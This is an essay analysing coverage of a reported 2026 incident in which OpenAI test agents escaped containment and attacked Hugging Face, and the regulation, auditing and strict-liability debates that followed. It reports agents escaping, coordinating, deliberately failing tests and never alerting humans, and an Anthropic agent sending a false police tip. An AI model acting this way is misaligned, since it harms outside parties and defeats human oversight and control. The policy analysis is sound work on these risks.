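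But OpenAI's closed test environment was a form of access control, and the agents got out of it. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The July outage also shows that an alert does little good if the company restarts the work without fixing the problem.

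Companies therefore have good reason to combine the defences. Access control limits what an agent can do, network monitoring can catch it going somewhere it shouldn't, and its written reasoning may reveal what it is planning before it acts. Kahn's remark about mind-reading overlooks this last advantage. Companies don't read employees' minds because they can't, and their security teams would surely want to if it were possible.

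The comparison with employees has other limits:

- **Speed.** Hundreds of agents joined the attack within hours. A security team that reviews alerts the next morning would be too late, so some controls have to act automatically.
- **Number and similarity.** A company seldom has to worry that most of its staff will turn on it in the same afternoon. More than 90% of the 533 agents on the message board during the main attack joined in.
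- **Reporting.** Companies often learn about a dishonest employee from a colleague. In roughly 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found between three and six cases of an agent considering whether to alert a human, and none did.
- **Deterrence.** Agents can't lose a salary or go to prison. Switching them off may not worry them much either, as Kahn reported that some agreed to "sacrifice themselves" by failing the test to help the others.

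Some of the differences between agents and employees help the company. It can give an agent no standing access, test it on a copy of its systems and shut down every instance at once, none of which it can reasonably do with its staff. The comparison is a good argument for giving agents less access. But if a company gave an agent the same access as a trusted employee because it monitors both, it would be taking a much bigger risk with the agent.

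According to the July reports, when Hugging Face tried to use a leading American model to defend itself, the model's safeguards blocked the work because analysing an attack looks much like preparing one. Hugging Face had to switch to GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. A company that plans to use AI in an emergency should find out beforehand whether its model's safeguards would block the work, a step Kahn did not include in his September advice.

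### "Civilizations" and "rogue" agents

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel tried to draw attention to the investigators' findings by describing the agents on the message board as several AI "civilizations". Critics objected that treating the agents like people distracted from OpenAI's responsibility and its weak security. Kahn agreed that OpenAI's accountability should remain the focus, but he defended the metaphor. He thought more people should be extremely concerned about the attack, and that comparing the agents to people, though imprecise, helps non-experts understand it, as metaphors often do in science.

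Critics of the word "rogue" include Glyn Moody, who called it an unhelpful human comparison in Techdirt and said it suits clickbait headlines and hides important issues. Moody didn't think the incidents were harmless, and described researchers' growing concern about them in the same article.

"Civilizations" conveys the agents' cooperation, which "software fault" would miss. They assigned one another work, set up mailboxes and developed a way to sign messages so that others couldn't impersonate them. But the word also suggests a society with its own origins and aims. These agents were copies of two models, almost all of them the unreleased one, and OpenAI had started them, set their tasks and given them computing budgets.

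"Rogue" is harder to defend, because it puts the blame on the agent. It is fair to say that agents went rogue and attacked Hugging Face, but that description leaves out what OpenAI could have done differently. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents with their safeguards off, gave many of them impossible tasks and failed to notice for a week that they had attacked another company. Kahn's comparison with rogue employees has the same weakness, since it makes the company that deploys the agent look like the victim.

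In the same newsletter, Kahn asks why OpenAI's security was so poor and calls for a regulator with the power to investigate, so he wasn't using such language to excuse the company. The critics' worry applies more to people who read only Fortune's headlines, several of which included "rogue".

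## Who Kahn thinks should answer for harm done by agents

In his newsletter of 1 September 2026, Kahn called it "imperative" to have a new public AI regulator that could investigate incidents like the attack on Hugging Face and compel frontier labs to cooperate and turn over evidence.

He based this on the limits of the outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI let them study only the attack itself, not how the agents had earlier escaped from the test environment and hacked their way across OpenAI's network, or exactly what happened after OpenAI discovered the attack. The investigators had six days on site and no access to the unreleased model that was mostly responsible. OpenAI had also failed to keep about 10% of the logs of the agents' activity.

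Kahn borrowed a comparison from Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer restricted a crash investigation in this way. The comparison is a good one, but it supports creating an independent investigator rather than a regulator. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes, while the Federal Aviation Administration writes and enforces the rules. The manufacturer usually helps the investigators, but it doesn't decide what they may look at. Such an investigator could exist without any agreement on what safety rules labs should follow.

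The power to compel evidence would have dealt with most of Kahn's complaints, but it would not have recovered the missing logs, which no longer exist. Preventing such losses would take a legal duty for labs to keep their logs. OpenAI also chose to bring in outsiders, and a lab that dislikes the publicity this caused could decide not to next time.

In the same newsletter, Kahn covered reports that the Trump administration was asking other G20 countries to support the "Carolina Principles", which would discourage governments from creating new AI regulators.

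### From audits to a regulator

Kahn had been covering weaker forms of oversight since January. In *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, Kahn (2026) reported that Miles Brundage, who had spent seven years at OpenAI, was starting the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote independent audits of frontier labs. Kahn summed up the idea as not letting AI companies "grade their own homework". The labs already tested their models and published many of the results, but Kahn pointed out that everyone else had to take their word for it.

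*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier AI audit as third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". The paper also calls for auditors to judge a lab's systems and practices against relevant standards. It proposes four levels of assurance. According to Kahn, the first resembles the limited outside testing that labs already pay for, and the fourth would be rigorous enough to support an international treaty.

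Brundage told Kahn that others besides governments could make labs accept audits. Large customers might insist on them before buying a model, insurers before writing a policy and investors before putting in money. One insurer, the AI Underwriting Company, had donated to AVERI. Kahn added that a lab that went public without having its risks audited could face shareholder lawsuits if something went wrong. He also noted that auditors are scarce because the labs can hire away most qualified people.

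Illinois acted before the market did. It will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). AVERI endorsed the bill. Brundage had hoped auditing would be in place before a crisis. The governor signed the law on 6 July, the day before OpenAI launched the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but the requirement doesn't start until 2028.

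On 3 March, Fortune had published an essay by Kahn on a dispute over what the government itself could do with AI. Anthropic wanted its contract with the Pentagon to rule out using its models to conduct mass surveillance of American citizens or to control fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use them for "any lawful purpose", and the government designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The essay's headline described the dispute as "the first real test for how we will control powerful AI" and added "We all failed".

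By September, federal judge Rita Lin had found the designation unlawful. Kahn reported that she ruled the Pentagon had skipped required procedures and tried to retaliate against Anthropic for refusing its terms. The designation stayed in force for the time being because the government had also relied on a second statute, which Anthropic had to challenge in another court.

The ruling complicates Kahn's case for a regulator. A body that can seize a lab's records could do a lot of damage if an administration used it to punish a company it disliked. That risk is a reason to make the regulator independent of the White House rather than to leave investigations to the labs.

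### The gap over models used only inside labs

In their 22 July article, Kahn and Forlini asked whether the attack would finally lead to AI safety regulation. The article's calls for binding rules came from other people. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wanted mandatory independent testing and mandatory disclosure of security incidents. Peter Wallich, who used to work at the UK's AI Security Institute, said most existing regulation was "fundamentally limited" because it didn't cover models that labs use only internally.

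Wallich's point applies to the attack, since nearly all the agents on the message board were copies of a model that OpenAI had not released. In June, President Trump had signed an executive order inviting labs to give the government access to new models 30 days before release. Even if giving access had been compulsory, it would have done nothing about a model that was already hacking other companies during testing.

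The government had some power over released models. Kahn and Forlini reported that in June it imposed temporary export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, after Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards. For two weeks, Anthropic had to switch off both models for everyone, including its own staff. The White House was also considering a self-regulatory body like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed a similar body that labs would at first join voluntarily. In September, Kahn asked for a power to compel evidence, which a voluntary body would not have.

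On 12 September, the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Three days later, *Push for AI regulation mounts* (Kahn, 2026) covered the growing demand for regulation and Trump's resistance to a slowdown.

### Anthropic's late disclosures

The next incidents were minor, but Anthropic took months to report them. *Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026) describes how one of Anthropic's internal agents tried to fill in State Department visa applications and sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The agent left some fields on the applications blank, so nobody processed them, and the tip went to spam. Anthropic seems to have found out only when it went back through its agents' logs.

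The White House ordered Anthropic and the other frontier labs to disclose any known "rogue AI" incidents immediately and help the affected organisations repair the damage. Kahn called this the closest the administration had come to requiring anything of the labs. Its earlier measures had been formally voluntary, although he thought they strongly implied that labs that refused would face restrictions on their products.

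The order covers only incidents that a lab knows about, so a lab that never searches its logs has nothing to report. Anthropic would have had nothing to report about the tip until it looked. A regulator could close this gap by requiring labs to search their logs regularly.

Kahn partly attributed the growing interest in strict liability to these incidents. He also mentioned an Axios report that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic were privately preparing for the backlash from a catastrophic incident, but noted that Axios cited no specific sources.

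### Strict liability and negligence

Under strict liability, a person or company is responsible for harm it causes even if it was careful and meant no harm. Kahn's example was a pet tiger, whose owner is strictly liable in many places for anyone it hurts. The comparison was already familiar among lawyers. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, used a pet tiger and dynamite to argue that AI developers should pay for the damage they cause.

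Most American injury cases depend instead on negligence, which means a failure to take reasonable care. To win a negligence case over the attack, Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI had been careless and that the carelessness caused its losses. It could point to the disabled safeguards and to OpenAI's decision to restart testing after the July outage. OpenAI could reply that nobody had yet established what reasonable care meant for tests like these. Under strict liability that reply would be irrelevant, because Hugging Face would only need to prove its losses and that OpenAI's agents had caused them. OpenAI has already said publicly that its agents carried out the attack.

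Hugging Face might win under either rule, because the evidence of carelessness is quite strong. The choice of rule matters more when a lab has been careful. Suppose that, after every reasonable precaution, a test still has a 1% chance of doing $100 million of damage to other people, so the expected damage is $1 million. A careful lab pays nothing under negligence, so it will run the test if it expects any benefit at all. Strict liability would make the lab pay for any damage, so it would run the test only if the result were worth more than $1 million to it.

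Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* argues for strict liability because some activities remain dangerous however carefully people carry them out. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, similarly questions whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care can't remove the risk that agents will harm outsiders.

American courts probably won't adopt strict liability for AI on their own. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports that Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, said this was unlikely under current law if courts saw AI as socially useful. Usefulness can't be the whole test, because courts already apply strict liability to blasting, which is also useful. But Weil says the rule covers activities that are uncommon as well as dangerous, and using an AI agent is no longer uncommon. Lawyers would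 have a better chance arguing that the dangerous activity is building frontier models, which only a few companies do.

For now, most victims would have to prove negligence. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that this may be easier than it sounds. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that alone, without examining the software. A court might similarly infer fault when an agent breaks into a company it had no instructions to access.

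OpenAI may provide an early test. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked it to preserve documents about the Hugging Face incident, according to Axios. On 16 November, California sued the company, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. That argument is closer to negligence than to strict liability. As of early December, it was too soon to know how a court would judge OpenAI's precautions.

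### Kahn's three objections

Kahn saw "big downsides" to strict liability. Fortune's summary of his newsletter gives three objections: it might not work, it could curtail open-source AI development, and it might push AI companies onto "their customers' turf". These objections can be tested against the detailed model bill in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology. The bill would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm caused by their models, and a developer could not defend itself by saying that a model had "acted on its own".

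The first objection is strong for the largest disasters. A company can't pay more than it has, so liability doesn't deter it from risking damage beyond that amount. Suppose a lab with $50 billion in assets and insurance runs a one-in-1,000 risk of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is $500 million, but the lab can expect to pay at most $50 million, a tenth of that. Insurance may not fill the gap. Solove (2026), in *Tiger King vs. AI Tiger King*, quotes Anthropic's warning, in the filing for its stock market listing, that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

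The bill would not apply to smaller incidents. It covers events that kill at least 100 people, seriously injure 500, significantly disrupt critical infrastructure or cause $1 billion in property damage, either at once or over 12 months. None of the agent incidents Kahn has covered appears to reach any of these thresholds. The bill is also limited to frontier models, and Anthropic described the agent that sent the false police tip as a "non-frontier research agent". Victims of such incidents would keep their existing rights to sue but gain no new ones.

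A lower threshold would cover more incidents but could discourage useful work. In the earlier example, suppose the test is worth $500,000 to the lab and $5 million to everyone else, perhaps because it finds a flaw in widely used software. A strictly liable lab would cancel the test to avoid $1 million in expected damages, even though running it would leave society $4.5 million better off. Ramakrishnan considers such "externalized benefits" in a discussion of strict liability in the Yale Journal on Regulation.

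Kahn's objection about open source is well founded for the largest models. Under the institute's bill, a developer that releases a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, would be liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes, including those caused by versions other people had modified. Because the developer can't recall the weights or monitor their use, it would be safest not to release them. The bill covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so it wouldn't affect most smaller open models.

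Supporters of the bill might say this is how it should work. Choi argues in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* that liability shouldn't depend on whether a model is open. Giving something away doesn't normally excuse the giver from the harm it does, and Choi thinks special treatment for open source relies on the discredited idea that charities should be immune from lawsuits.

Yet open models can also prevent harm. Hugging Face used a Chinese one to defend itself, and Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University told Kahn and Forlini that American policy should support open models able to compete with China's. Because American courts would find it hard to collect damages from a Chinese developer with no assets in the United States, strict liability could leave American companies more dependent on Chinese models in an emergency. Robert Trager of the University of Oxford thought governments were more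 likely to restrict open models, and said they would then owe organisations help with their defence.

The objection that labs might move into their customers' businesses is the most relevant to Fortune's readers. If a lab had to pay for whatever a bank's agents did with its model, it would have a reason to control how the bank used the model. It might prefer to offer the financial service itself and keep the profits that come with the risk. The institute's bill would strengthen this incentive, because it exempts businesses that deploy a model and voids contracts that make them cover the developer's losses.

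But a lab could also raise its prices or refuse risky customers, which would be much easier than becoming a bank. Labs also had other reasons to expand, since OpenAI was already turning Codex into a general business agent in March, long before strict liability gained support. The incentive to expand would be weaker if customers shared the liability. Lior thinks companies that host or deploy a model may deserve some of it when their choices contribute to the harm. Several senators from both parties want to make users as well as makers liable for the misuse of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Companies would then have less reason to fear competition from the labs, but they could be held liable for harm done by their own agents.

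### Why liability needs a regulator

Some opponents of regulation have embraced liability as an alternative. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, criticised the investors Joe Lonsdale and David Sacks for this. Marcus wants AI companies to pay for the damage they cause, but points out that aviation has both liability and regulation and needs both. He made a similar argument to the Senate in 2023, when Senator Josh Hawley suggested letting people sue because agencies usually end up serving the industries they regulate. Marcus replied that lawsuits can take a decade or more.

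Hawley had a point about the threat of a lawsuit, which can change a company's behaviour long before a verdict. Calo thinks even negligence law can push AI companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security. But the threat is weak if victims never learn whose agent harmed them. Hugging Face couldn't name its attacker at first, and the Philadelphia police had no reason to connect a spam message with Anthropic. The institute's bill would give victims six years to sue after they discover an injury, which helps only if they can also find out who caused it.

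Strict liability could make this problem worse, because a lab that searches its old logs and reports what it finds may be giving claimants most of the evidence they need. American law partly addresses this in aviation by barring claimants from using the Safety Board's conclusions about the cause of a crash as evidence in damages suits. Kahn's regulator might need similar protection for its findings, along with the power to make labs search their logs. Otherwise, a lab's lawyers could reasonably advise it not to search.
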